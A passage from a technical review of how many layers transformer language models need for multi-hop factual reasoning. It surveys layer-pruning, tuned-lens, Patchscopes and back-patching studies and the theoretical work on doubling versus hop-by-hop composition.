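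Gupta and colleagues call this guessing and refining, but going from "the" to "Yoko" requires understanding the sentence and recalling the fact, which is more than a small adjustment to a nearly finished prediction. It is also unclear whether the model ever uses the early guess. The tuned lens is fitted to match the final output, so when a layer holds little information, predicting a frequent token gives the lens the lowest expected error. To check whether the lens was simply biased towards such tokens, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with a thousand times fewer updates from the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes bias in the lens a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that later layers start from "the" and correct it.

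Their results are more useful for deciding whether the later layers translate an answer that has already been found or are still computing it. The tuned lens already allows for linear differences between the layers' representations, yet nouns, verbs and adjectives first became its top prediction at around layer 20 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Determiners such as "the" did so at around layer 5. If the first half had already computed the harder words and merely stored them in another linear form, the tuned lens should have decoded them sooner. Some of the second half's work on these words therefore seems to be more than translation, although the answer could still have been present in a form that no linear map can read.

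Multiple-choice questions show a similar division. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the letters A, B, C and D rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the leading letter kept changing in the second half. Gupta and colleagues also copied vectors from a run on film reviews, where the possible answers were "positive" and "negative", into a run on an MMLU question. When they copied vectors in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but when they did so in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". This confirms that the vector at the answer position eventually fixes the kind of answer, but doesn't show when the model chooses between the letters. The model might compare the options in the second half, or it might work out the content of the right answer earlier and then look up its letter.

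### Late layers in generated answers

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* presents the most direct objection to treating late layers as minor. It removes one layer at a time and measures the drop in test scores, which depends heavily on how the model gives its answers. When MMLU was scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, only the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B mattered much. When the models had to write out an answer to the same questions, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops.

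The results on other tasks vary as well.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Most sensitive layers | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early | About 30 points |
| Finding a value in a list of key-value pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | First few | About 80 points |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early, with some losses into the middle | About 6 points |
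| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Written answer | 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 points |
| GSM8K with chain of thought | Llama 3.1 8B | Written answer | Early and middle | About 60 points |

A loss of more than 50 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers only refine probabilities. Of the three sensitive layers in Qwen3-8B, layer 23, about two thirds of the way through the model, is the best evidence for late reasoning. Layer 6 is early, and layer 35 is the last of the 36 layers, which are numbered from zero. Removing layer 35 may break the model's ability to turn a result into a token, which would ruin any written answer even if no reasoning takes place there. Csordás and colleagues also treat the last few layers as different from the rest of the second half. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest losses came from early and middle layers.

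Small errors also matter more in long answers. Suppose removing a layer causes a mistake that makes the answer wrong at 1 percent of tokens. On multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, accuracy would fall by about one point. But the chance of writing a 150-token solution without such a mistake would be $0.99^{150}$, or about 22 percent. The layer could therefore be essential for GSM8K even if it makes only a slight difference to each prediction.

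*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found this kind of accumulation when it compared models with and without some of their layers. The two differed little at the first generated token, since both had the same prompt. They then began to write different tokens, and the gap grew sharply as each model continued from its own text. Altered vectors stored from earlier tokens also widened the gap.

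This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Csordás and colleagues compare runs on the same fixed text, so a late layer can affect later tokens only through the residual stream and attention. When a model generates its own text, a late layer can also change which token the model writes, and that token becomes part of the input to every later pass. A layer can therefore have almost no effect on later tokens when the text is fixed but a decisive effect when the model generates it.

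Accumulated error may not explain everything, though. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also removed single layers and found that some removals sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test. Scores on XSUM, a summarisation task, stayed largely stable even though it also requires generating text. Mathematics and code could need computations that summaries don't. Another possible reason is that a summary can still be good with a word changed, while one wrong digit ruins a calculation. The most sensitive layers were in different places in Qwen and Mistral models, so models don't all seem to share a fixed region for reasoning.

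### What refinement can include

The skipping experiments can't distinguish refinement from the last step of a chain. Take the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Suppose layer 20 adds Lennon to the residual stream, and layer 50 uses this to add Ono at the final token. No later layer uses Ono for a further step, and later tokens can get the name from the text once the model has written it. Skipping layer 50 would therefore change the current prediction and hardly anything else. Skipping a layer that only raised the probability of "Yoko" from 60 to 80 percent would show the same pattern, even though layer 50 completes the second hop and that layer doesn't.

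Swapping Lennon for Springsteen in layer 50's input could show whether that layer looks up the spouse itself, because only then would its output switch to Scialfa. Weak interactions among the late layers don't answer this question, since each of them could still be using results from the first half.

Those weak interactions are evidence against a long chain of steps within the second half. If layer 50 passed a result to layer 60, and layer 60 passed another to layer 70, skipping layer 50 should strongly change layer 60's contribution at some token. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum to catch such cases. Ten GSM8K examples may contain few of them, because the solutions write out their steps and so rarely require many in a single pass. This is one reason to repeat the measurement on harder problems, which Csordás and colleagues do using a summary number called the depth score. On the text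 tested here, the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B may well compute a final step from what the lower half has prepared, but it shows little sign of computing several in a row.

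## How many layers a chain of dependent steps requires

To judge whether a model has more layers than it needs, we need to know how many layers a chain of dependent steps takes. That number depends heavily on whether the facts in the chain are in the prompt or in the model's weights.

Researchers study this through k-hop composition. They treat a relation such as "spouse of" as a function that turns one entity into another, and a k-hop question applies $k$ such functions in turn. If the starting entity is $e$, the answer is

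$$r_k(\dots r_2(r_1(e)) \dots)$$

In the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", $e$ is the song, $r_1$ gives its performer, $r_2$ gives that person's spouse, and $k$ is 2.

### Following links one by one or doubling them

Suppose a prompt lists eight links in reverse order (H→I, G→H, ..., A→B) and then asks where the chain starting at A ends. The direct method follows one link at a time. One layer (or group of layers) finds B, the next finds C, and so on until the eighth finds I.

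The doubling method relies on a layer updating all tokens at once. Each link has its own position in the prompt. In every round, each position looks up the link that begins where its own ends and joins the two. For example, the position with A→B attends to the position with B→C, copies the endpoint, and now holds A→C. In the same round, C→D becomes C→E.

| | Began as A→B | Began as C→D | Began as E→F | Began as G→H |
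|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | A→C | C→E | E→G | G→I |
| After round 2 | A→E | C→G | E→I | G→I |
| After round 3 | A→I | C→I | E→I | G→I |

Eight hops take three rounds instead of eight, and a thousand hops would take ten. In general, $k$ hops take $\log_2 k$ rounds, rounded up. Much of the work is not needed for any one question, since the answer for A never uses C→G, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel anyway.

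Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can perform a chain of $k$ dependent lookups with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. Each lookup, or hop, works like an induction head. It finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the previous occurrence of the final "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The previous occurrence of that "b" is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". In their construction, the first two layers form an induction head, which finds the one-hop answer, and each further layer doubles the number of hops, so sixteen hops take six layers.

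Their proof that much shallower models can't do it rests on a conjecture about networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds. Each computer has too little memory for the whole input. The conjecture is that such a network needs a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings of half the size. Sanford and colleagues show that these networks can imitate a transformer, with the number of rounds proportional to the number of layers. If the conjecture holds, the depth needed for $k$ hops grows at least in proportion to $\log k$. The result covers long chains in long inputs, and only models whose width times number of attention heads grows more slowly than $k$. Some limit on width is necessary, because a wide enough model could gather the entire input at one token and let a single feed-forward step do the rest. (The theory allows that step to compute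 any function at all.)

They also trained small models with two to six layers on random strings of 100 tokens, with the number of hops drawn from 0 to 16 and given in the input. The two-layer model learned only 1 hop. Models with three, four, five and six layers learned up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, so each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn. The formula allows somewhat more, such as 15 hops with five layers.

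The attention patterns suggest that the models had learned to double the number of hops covered with each layer. On a 16-hop example, heads in layers 3 to 6 of the six-layer model attended mainly to the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, where exact doubling would give 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but required many more parameters. A wide five-layer model had 4.0 million, compared with 1.2 million for a narrow six-layer model.

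### Tracking states and finding paths

Doubling also works on problems that look less like a chain of facts, such as tracking a ball under one of three cups through a long list of swaps. Each swap maps cup positions to cup positions, so two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement. A model can therefore combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finding the ball in about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ swaps.

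This is an example of recognising a regular language, a set of strings that a device with a fixed number of states can check by reading one symbol at a time. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough to recognise any regular language and to decide graph connectivity, which is whether a path joins two points in a network. To decide connectivity, the model first computes which points are one step apart, then which are within two steps, then four. The proofs use looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, but an ordinary model can do the same with as many layers as the looped model applies in total.

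Other ways of adding computation scale worse on these problems. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth would need either a width that grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ or a number of chain-of-thought steps that grows faster than $\log n$. Adding layers is not necessarily better in practice, because a model can write as many steps as a problem needs, while developers fix the number of layers in advance.

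Merrill and Sabharwal estimate what their results imply for models of familiar sizes.

| Layers | Regular languages, string length | Connectivity, points in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 2.1 billion |

The string lengths are slightly too high because they come from setting $4\log_2 n + 5$ equal to the number of layers, while the construction rounds the logarithm up to a whole number. With rounding, it guarantees 64 symbols for 32 layers and about 262,000 for 80. The graph sizes do follow from the graph construction's layer count, $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$, but that construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space. This is about two million tokens for 128 points and roughly $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion, so an 80-layer model would run out of space for tokens long before it needed more layers.

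These figures are what one hand-built method can guarantee, and trained models can exceed them. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to track rearrangements of five objects, which is among the hardest regular-language problems. For each model they recorded the furthest position at which it was still at least 95 percent accurate, and kept the best of several training runs. With the width fixed at 512 and depths from 6 to 24 layers, the results fit the line

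$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

Doubling the input length thus took about five more layers. According to the line, a 24-layer model can handle about 310 symbols, whereas the construction guarantees only 16.

Widening a six-layer model helped far less, adding about seven symbols per doubling of width. According to the two fits, going from 23 symbols to 46 takes either five more layers or a model nine times as wide. Depth has a large advantage here, but the training data consisted entirely of problems that reward it.

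### Why doubling doesn't carry over to stored facts

Doubling requires the model to combine later links before it has resolved the earlier ones. When the links are in the prompt, the model can start combining E→F with F→G at the position that holds E→F while it is still working out where A leads. A question about stored facts has no positions that hold the later links. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" names two relations and a song, so the model can immediately look up only the link from the song to its performer.

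The model could instead try to combine the relations into a single function, "spouse of the performer of", before applying it to the song, but that function is a table with an entry for every song. A combined rearrangement of three cups has only three entries, which fit easily into one vector, while a combined relation over 500 people has 500. The model could also store the combinations in its weights, but 20 relations form 400 ordered pairs, so it would have to store 200,000 two-hop facts about 500 people in addition to the 10,000 basic ones.

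Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a case in between, in which links from the prompt alternate with links in the weights. Doubling still works there, and $\log_2 k + 1$ layers are enough, because the prompt lists where every item goes at every step. Each entry of the combined table therefore has its own position, and the first layer only has to add the stored links to these entries. The obstacle to doubling in an ordinary question is thus the lack of positions for all the intermediate results, rather than the use of stored knowledge.

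*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to answer k-hop questions about stored facts in one pass, both using $k$ layers. In one, every layer contains a complete lookup table for all the facts. In the other, the starting entity's vector already holds the outcome of every possible route from it, which means 160,000 routes for 20 relations and four hops, and each layer discards the routes that don't match the next relation. The paper also proves that a one-pass model can't keep both its vectors and its weights small, although the bound is loose for vectors of intermediate size. This bound is on storage, so it doesn't rule out a method with fewer than $k$ layers.

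The lookup-table method has to repeat the facts because, as *DiscoLoop* (2026) points out, an ordinary transformer needs the second fact to be available in its later layers. Chain of thought removes the need for this repetition. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a single layer is then enough for any number of hops, because each name the model writes lets it start the next hop from that entity's own vector.

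Current models also combine facts from the prompt more reliably than facts from memory. In the main comparison of *ImplicitHop* (2026), the three models, with reasoning turned off, combined three facts from the prompt at least 94 percent of the time, but two facts from memory only 37 to 64 percent of the time, even though they could recall every fact.

### Learning to chain stored facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, tested whether a model can learn such chains at all. They invented 500 people and 20 relations between them, such as "instructor" and "teacher", and a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations. They trained 12-layer models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on all the facts and a sample of questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The test questions combined the same facts in ways that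 were not in the training data. The training questions included no intermediate steps, so the models had to answer in one pass.

The models learned to answer questions with two, three and four hops almost perfectly, but the number of training questions they needed rose steeply with the number of hops. The table gives the smallest number of training questions that brought accuracy above 80 percent. The shares are calculated from the number of questions each world allows.

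| Hops | Small world: questions needed | Share of possible questions | Large world: questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Compared with two hops, three hops needed 5 times as many questions in the small world and 10 times as many in the large one. Four hops needed 20 and 100 times as many, respectively. The true growth could be steeper, since Yao and colleagues did not test whether fewer questions would be enough for two hops. But the models needed a smaller share of all possible questions as the number of hops grew, so they did not simply memorise more of them.

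The difficulty came mainly from the number of ways to combine relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from the two-hop budget, even though each answer still required four facts.

To see how a successful four-hop model found its answers, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to read an entity from the residual stream. Only the last token before the answer consistently carried all the bridge entities. They then used activation patching at that token, copying in a vector from a question that differed in one entity along the chain. Changing the first entity reduced the probability of the right answer most at layer 1. Changing the second reduced it mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had an effect at higher layers still.

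This is good evidence that the model used the direct method, looking up one entity after another as it moved up the layers. It is slightly weaker evidence of composition than the Lennon-to-Springsteen test would give, because Yao and colleagues measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, not whether the model switched to the answer that fits the new entity.

They also trained shallower models on the small world, using the amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

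| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

To reach 90 percent, the models needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. Each additional hop took one more layer, as the direct method predicts. But this is only three data points, and at the 80 percent threshold from the main experiment, three and four hops both need four layers. Doubling would also predict equal depth for three and four hops, because both take two rounds. The patching results are therefore better evidence for the direct method than the layer counts are.

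Yao and colleagues back the linear growth with a theorem. For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads, vectors of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits per number,

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The argument is that each attention head in each layer can carry only a limited number of bits to the end of the question. The relations come before the person's name, so the model processes them without knowing whom the question is about. The last few tokens then have to collect everything they need about the combined relation through attention. Longer chains can produce more distinct combined relations, so telling them apart takes more bits and eventually more layers.

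The theorem assumes that the name doesn't affect where the model attends. The paper calls this assumption reasonable but has no proof without it. The theorem is also a worst-case result, which holds for some sets of relations, while others may allow shortcuts. The bound is also very weak. For the 12-layer model here, with 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, $8pdH$ is about 1.2 million, assuming 16 bits per number. The theorem therefore requires a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. It supports linear growth in principle, but the evidence for one layer per hop at four hops comes from experiments.

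### What a model can express and what it learns

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find it. Wang and colleagues show that about $\log_2 k$ layers are enough to solve their mixed task, but if all the examples have $k$ steps, a broad class of learning methods that resemble gradient descent needs either data or computing time that grows exponentially with $k$. Getting only some of the steps right doesn't help predict the final answer, so the learner gets no signal that it is making progress.

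Easier examples provide that signal. If the data also contain chains of one, two, four and more steps, the amount of data needed grows only as a power of $k$, whether the easy examples come first or all lengths are mixed together. In a small experiment, a standard transformer failed to learn four-step chains from four-step examples alone but succeeded with a mixture of one, two and four steps. Sanford and colleagues' models that learned to double had also trained on a mixture.

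The order of training questions seems to matter more when the model has to recall stored facts. In the large world, Yao and colleagues introduced two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop, which cut the four-hop requirement from 100 times the two-hop budget to 5 times. Mixing the questions from the start helped only modestly. The proof for mixtures applies to a simplified model with some weights set by hand, so it may not extend to recalled facts.

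Twelve layers were already enough to express the solution in the small-world experiment, and adding more did not make it noticeably easier to learn. When Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the medium and large GPT-2 designs, which have 24 and 36 layers, the models still needed 5 times as many training examples for three hops as for two, and 20 times as many for four.

In an older study, *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues built families of models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each family, deeper models had narrower feed-forward steps, which kept the parameter count the same. The researchers trained the models on ordinary web text, tuned them on tasks such as translating sentences into logical formulas, and tested them on new combinations of familiar words and structures.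 This skill is different from k-hop recall, but both require a model to put known pieces together.

Petty and colleagues found that deeper models did better than shallower ones, even at equal perplexity. But most of the gain came from the first few layers, and on three of the four tasks accuracy levelled off between two and six layers, regardless of model size. The improvement was largely limited to familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as an object when the model had seen it only as a subject. Even the deep models in the largest family consistently failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in the training examples.

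Web text is also a poor source of the examples that helped in the synthetic experiments. With only 20 relations and 100 starting people, a model needed two million four-hop questions, or 100,000 if it trained on easier ones first. Ordinary text involves far more relations, and few combinations of four are likely to occur often. Writers also tend to state the intermediate facts, which lets a model predict the next token with a single hop. Training may therefore have done little to teach a language model long chains, even if it has enough layers for them.

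## How trained models answer multi-hop questions in one pass

Ordinary language models answer some multi-hop questions without writing down any steps, even though they aren't specifically trained on millions of four-hop questions. The simplest guess is that they use the direct method that Yao and colleagues found in their small models, working through the hops in order from earlier to later layers.

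Call the song $e_0$, Lennon $e_1$ and Ono $e_2$. The hop-by-hop hypothesis states that the model computes

$$e_i = F_i(e_{i-1}, r_i), \quad i = 1, \dots, k$$

where a group of layers carries out each step $F_i$, and the group for each hop sits above the group for the hop before. If $\ell(e_i)$ is the lowest layer at which researchers can read $e_i$ from the residual stream, the hypothesis predicts

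$$\ell(e_1) < \ell(e_2) < \dots < \ell(e_k)$$

Lennon should therefore become readable at a lower layer than Ono, although the two names may appear at different tokens. If Ono becomes readable first, either the model reached Ono without using Lennon as an intermediate step, or the reading method failed to detect Lennon at the layer where he first appeared.

### Evidence that the bridge entity comes first

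In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for each hop separately in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts. To find the first hop, they compared prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same prompt about "Thriller". They used the logit lens at the end of the song title to check whether "Superstition" made the first token of "Stevie Wonder" more probable than "Thriller" did. At the best layer, it did for 71 percent of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 50 percent by chance.

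For the second hop, the researchers nudged the vector in the direction that strengthens "Stevie" and checked whether the final prediction moved closer to the one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64 percent of prompts in the smallest model and 61 percent in the largest. The largest model, which has 80 layers to the smallest's 32, therefore did better only on the first hop. It is also wider, so that gain may not come from depth.

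Biran and colleagues then measured the layer at which each entity first appears, with a method called Patchscopes. They take a vector from the two-hop question and use it to replace the vector of a placeholder, "x", at the end of a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions. The model then continues the text. If it writes about John Lennon, the vector encoded Lennon in a form that the model can use. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked on questions that the models answered correctly.

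| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity, at the end of the first entity's name | Answer, at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

The bridge entity comes first in all six models, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers also looked for signs that information moves from the first entity to the final token, partly by blocking attention between the two across seven neighbouring layers and checking whether the answer changed. They found these signs in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

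The two Llama 3 models are the most informative about depth. The larger one has 48 more layers, but its bridge entity appears 18 layers later, and the two hops are about as close together as in the smaller model. The answer is first readable before the midpoint in both. Llama 3 70B thus has about 49 layers left after the second hop, which should be plenty for a third, though those layers may not store the facts it would need. (The averages cover only the questions where Patchscopes found the entity, so small differences between them mean little.)

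In three of the six models, the answer became readable at the final token in an earlier layer than the bridge entity did, which fits the hypothesis less well. In Llama 3 70B, the answer appeared there at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge entity at 35.2. The final token may receive only part of the information about Lennon, enough to look up his wife but not enough to identify him with Patchscopes. Or some of the second hop may happen elsewhere.

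### When the second hop starts too late

Models often fail a two-hop question even when they can recall each fact separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that in these cases the bridge entity appears too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at a later layer when the model failed (11.9) than when it succeeded (8.9). But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

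They tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, reran the same question, and inserted the vector at an earlier layer of the same token. For example, the vector for "Imagine" from layer 15 might go in at layer 5. Layers that first ran before Lennon was available then process a vector that already contains him. This gives the model extra steps without new parameters.

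Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions the models had failed, depending on the model and the token. In Llama 3 8B, it fixed 39 percent when applied at the end of the first entity's name and 47 percent at the final token. This is strong evidence that many failures don't come from missing knowledge.

Some of the back-patching successes could be luck, because a question counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved all the answers that were already correct, but under the same rule, this required only one harmless combination per question. They don't present back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

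At least for newly learned facts, the order in which a model's layers store them doesn't fully explain why it fails to combine them in one pass. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts and forced them to store the facts in the correct order across the layers. The models still could not combine two separately learned facts without chain of thought, and encouraging the first hop didn't help either. They did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when they had learned one of the facts in ordinary pretraining.

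### Replacing the bridge entity

Reading a name from the stream doesn't show that the model uses it. A replacement test can, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the bridge entity is Texas.

The researchers first built a more interpretable copy of the model, in which about 30 million features replace the MLP steps. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the act of naming a capital. They traced which features influence which others on this prompt, then changed the corresponding features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers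 replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence of composition because replacing the bridge entity changed the answer to match. The model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route to reach the same answer. It is less clear how common such cases are, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and describe their examples as a biased sample of successes. The experiment also doesn't measure how many layers the two steps needed.

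### When the answer becomes readable first

Two-hop questions are a weak test of whether models resolve hops in strict order, because they have only one bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* used questions with up to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that compared the three accounts of depth). The team applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on questions where the models got each individual fact and the final answer right.

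The table compares the average layer where the first bridge entity becomes readable at the question's subject with the average layer where the answer becomes readable at the final token. The last column covers only the questions where Patchscopes found both.

| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B: answer | Llama 3 8B: questions with the answer first |
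|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the three bridge entities and the answer become readable at the final token in the reverse of the predicted order, with the answer at layer 4.2, the third bridge entity at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. A model that computed the answer strictly hop by hop could not produce this order if Patchscopes detected each entity as soon as it was present. But in GPT-J, the averages in the table follow the predicted order at every length.

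Liu and colleagues instead propose a recall-and-extract account, in which early MLP steps recall many facts that the context makes likely, at several tokens at once, and later attention steps pick out the information that answers the question. A four-hop question ends with words that narrow down the answer, so the final token may already hold a plausible candidate before the model has worked through the chain. The hop-by-hop pattern would then be only the most common route to an answer. On this account, back-patching works because it strengthens the early recall of the answer.

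What we can infer about the model from the inversion depends partly on how Patchscopes works. In the procedure that Biran and colleagues introduced and Liu and colleagues follow, the experimenter inserts a vector at every layer of the second prompt and generates three continuations each time, so in a 32-layer model each vector has about 96 chances to produce the right entity. If an early vector carried no information and each continuation named the right entity by luck 1 percent of the time, the probability that at least one did so would be $1 - 0.99^{96}$, or 62 percent. Countries and cities are easy to guess, and an entity that is easier to guess will seem to appear earlier.

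Liu and colleagues acknowledge that continuations from early layers can be random, so they repeated the analysis with only the tenth of continuations most similar to the question. The inversion on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they chose this tenth from the whole dataset, and to 0.8 when they chose it separately for each question. On three-hop questions, the answer appeared almost three layers after the first bridge entity when they chose the tenth separately for each question.

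A more basic objection is that the model may not use the early answer. To test this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the question's subject and saved the resulting vectors. They then copied these one at a time into a run without noise and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early vectors at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than replacing those at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing early vectors at the last few tokens lowered it much less than replacing the subject's vectors.

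So the model with the clearer inversion seems to rely less on its early information at the end of the question. The inversion is better evidence against a strict order of appearance than against composition, because Llama 3 8B could contain an early guess and still derive its final answer from the chain. Replacing a bridge entity in these longer questions, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, would show whether the early guess and the final answer both change accordingly.

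### How tests exclude shortcuts

A shortcut lets a model give the right answer without combining the facts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could connect her name directly with the United States, or ignore her name and guess the United States because it is a common answer to questions about countries. Removing her name from the question can reveal the guess, but not the direct connection, which depends on her name.

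In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a test designed to limit shortcuts. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if its starting entity and answer never occurred in the same document. For each model, they also dropped questions it could answer without the starting entity, and responses that spelled out the intermediate step. They then measured how often models got the two-hop answer right when they knew both facts. In an older dataset, they found that 85 percent of questions had a starting entity and answer that occurred together in a single public training corpus.

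With these controls, the models scored about a third as high as on similar questions without them. GPT-4o answered 7.6 percent of the two-hop questions correctly in one pass but 92.8 percent with chain of thought. The one-pass score is low mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions use a year as the bridge entity. GPT-4o got 5.7 percent of the year questions right but 84.5 percent of those with a country as the bridge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost the same contrast. The country figures come from at most 166 questions, but the gap is too large to be noise.

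A shortage of layers can't easily explain this gap, since both kinds of question take two hops in the same model. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also found the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

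The filter could make models look worse than they are on ordinary questions, because the questions it leaves join facts that writers rarely connect. It discards the question about "Imagine" because Lennon and Ono share many documents, even though a model could still work out the answer in two steps. There is some evidence of composition even under strict conditions. For OLMo 7B, the researchers could search the training data. In 13 of 110 suitable cases, the model gave the two-hop answer at some point in training, although the starting entity and the answer had never appeared together in that data. In 12 of those 13, it had learned the two separate facts first.

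### What a model has to see in training

To control exactly what a model was exposed to, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people with birthdays, employers and other attributes, and gave each a friend and an enemy. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on everyone's biography. One group also appeared in two-hop statements, such as a sentence about the birthday of someone's friend, while a held-out group appeared only in biographies. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group.

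After fine-tuning on questions about three quarters of the first group, the models answered questions about the rest of that group and about the held-out group. The table shows accuracy for some of the training mixtures.

| Two-hop text in pretraining | Two-hop questions, exposed group | Two-hop questions, held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Names the friend or enemy in between | 2% | 2% |
| Leaves out the person in between | 54% | 1% |
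| Leaves out the person in between, written as structured data | 71% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and structured data | 76% | 1% |

The held-out group stayed at 1 or 2 percent in all nine mixtures, even when the model knew most of the separate facts. Both groups also stayed at that level on three-hop questions. The 76 percent may overstate how well the models combine facts, because the test people from the exposed group were new only to the fine-tuning, and the pretraining text may already have stated some of their two-hop facts. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

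Three standard sizes of GPT-2, with 12, 24 and 36 layers, all scored 1 percent on two-hop questions about the held-out group when trained without the added two-hop text. The extra layers and width did not make up for the missing training examples here.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to compositions is necessary, but the fine-tuning experiments in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggest a narrower condition, because in them a new fact could combine with one from ordinary pretraining. The second fact may be the main one that has to appear in compositions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that, in small models trained from scratch, a new first hop could still work but a second hop never used in a composition failed, because the upper layers had learned only to turn finished answers into output. In the experiment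 by Karmim and colleagues, both facts about a held-out person always lacked this exposure, so the results can't show whether both facts need it or mainly the second.

### How many hops recent models manage

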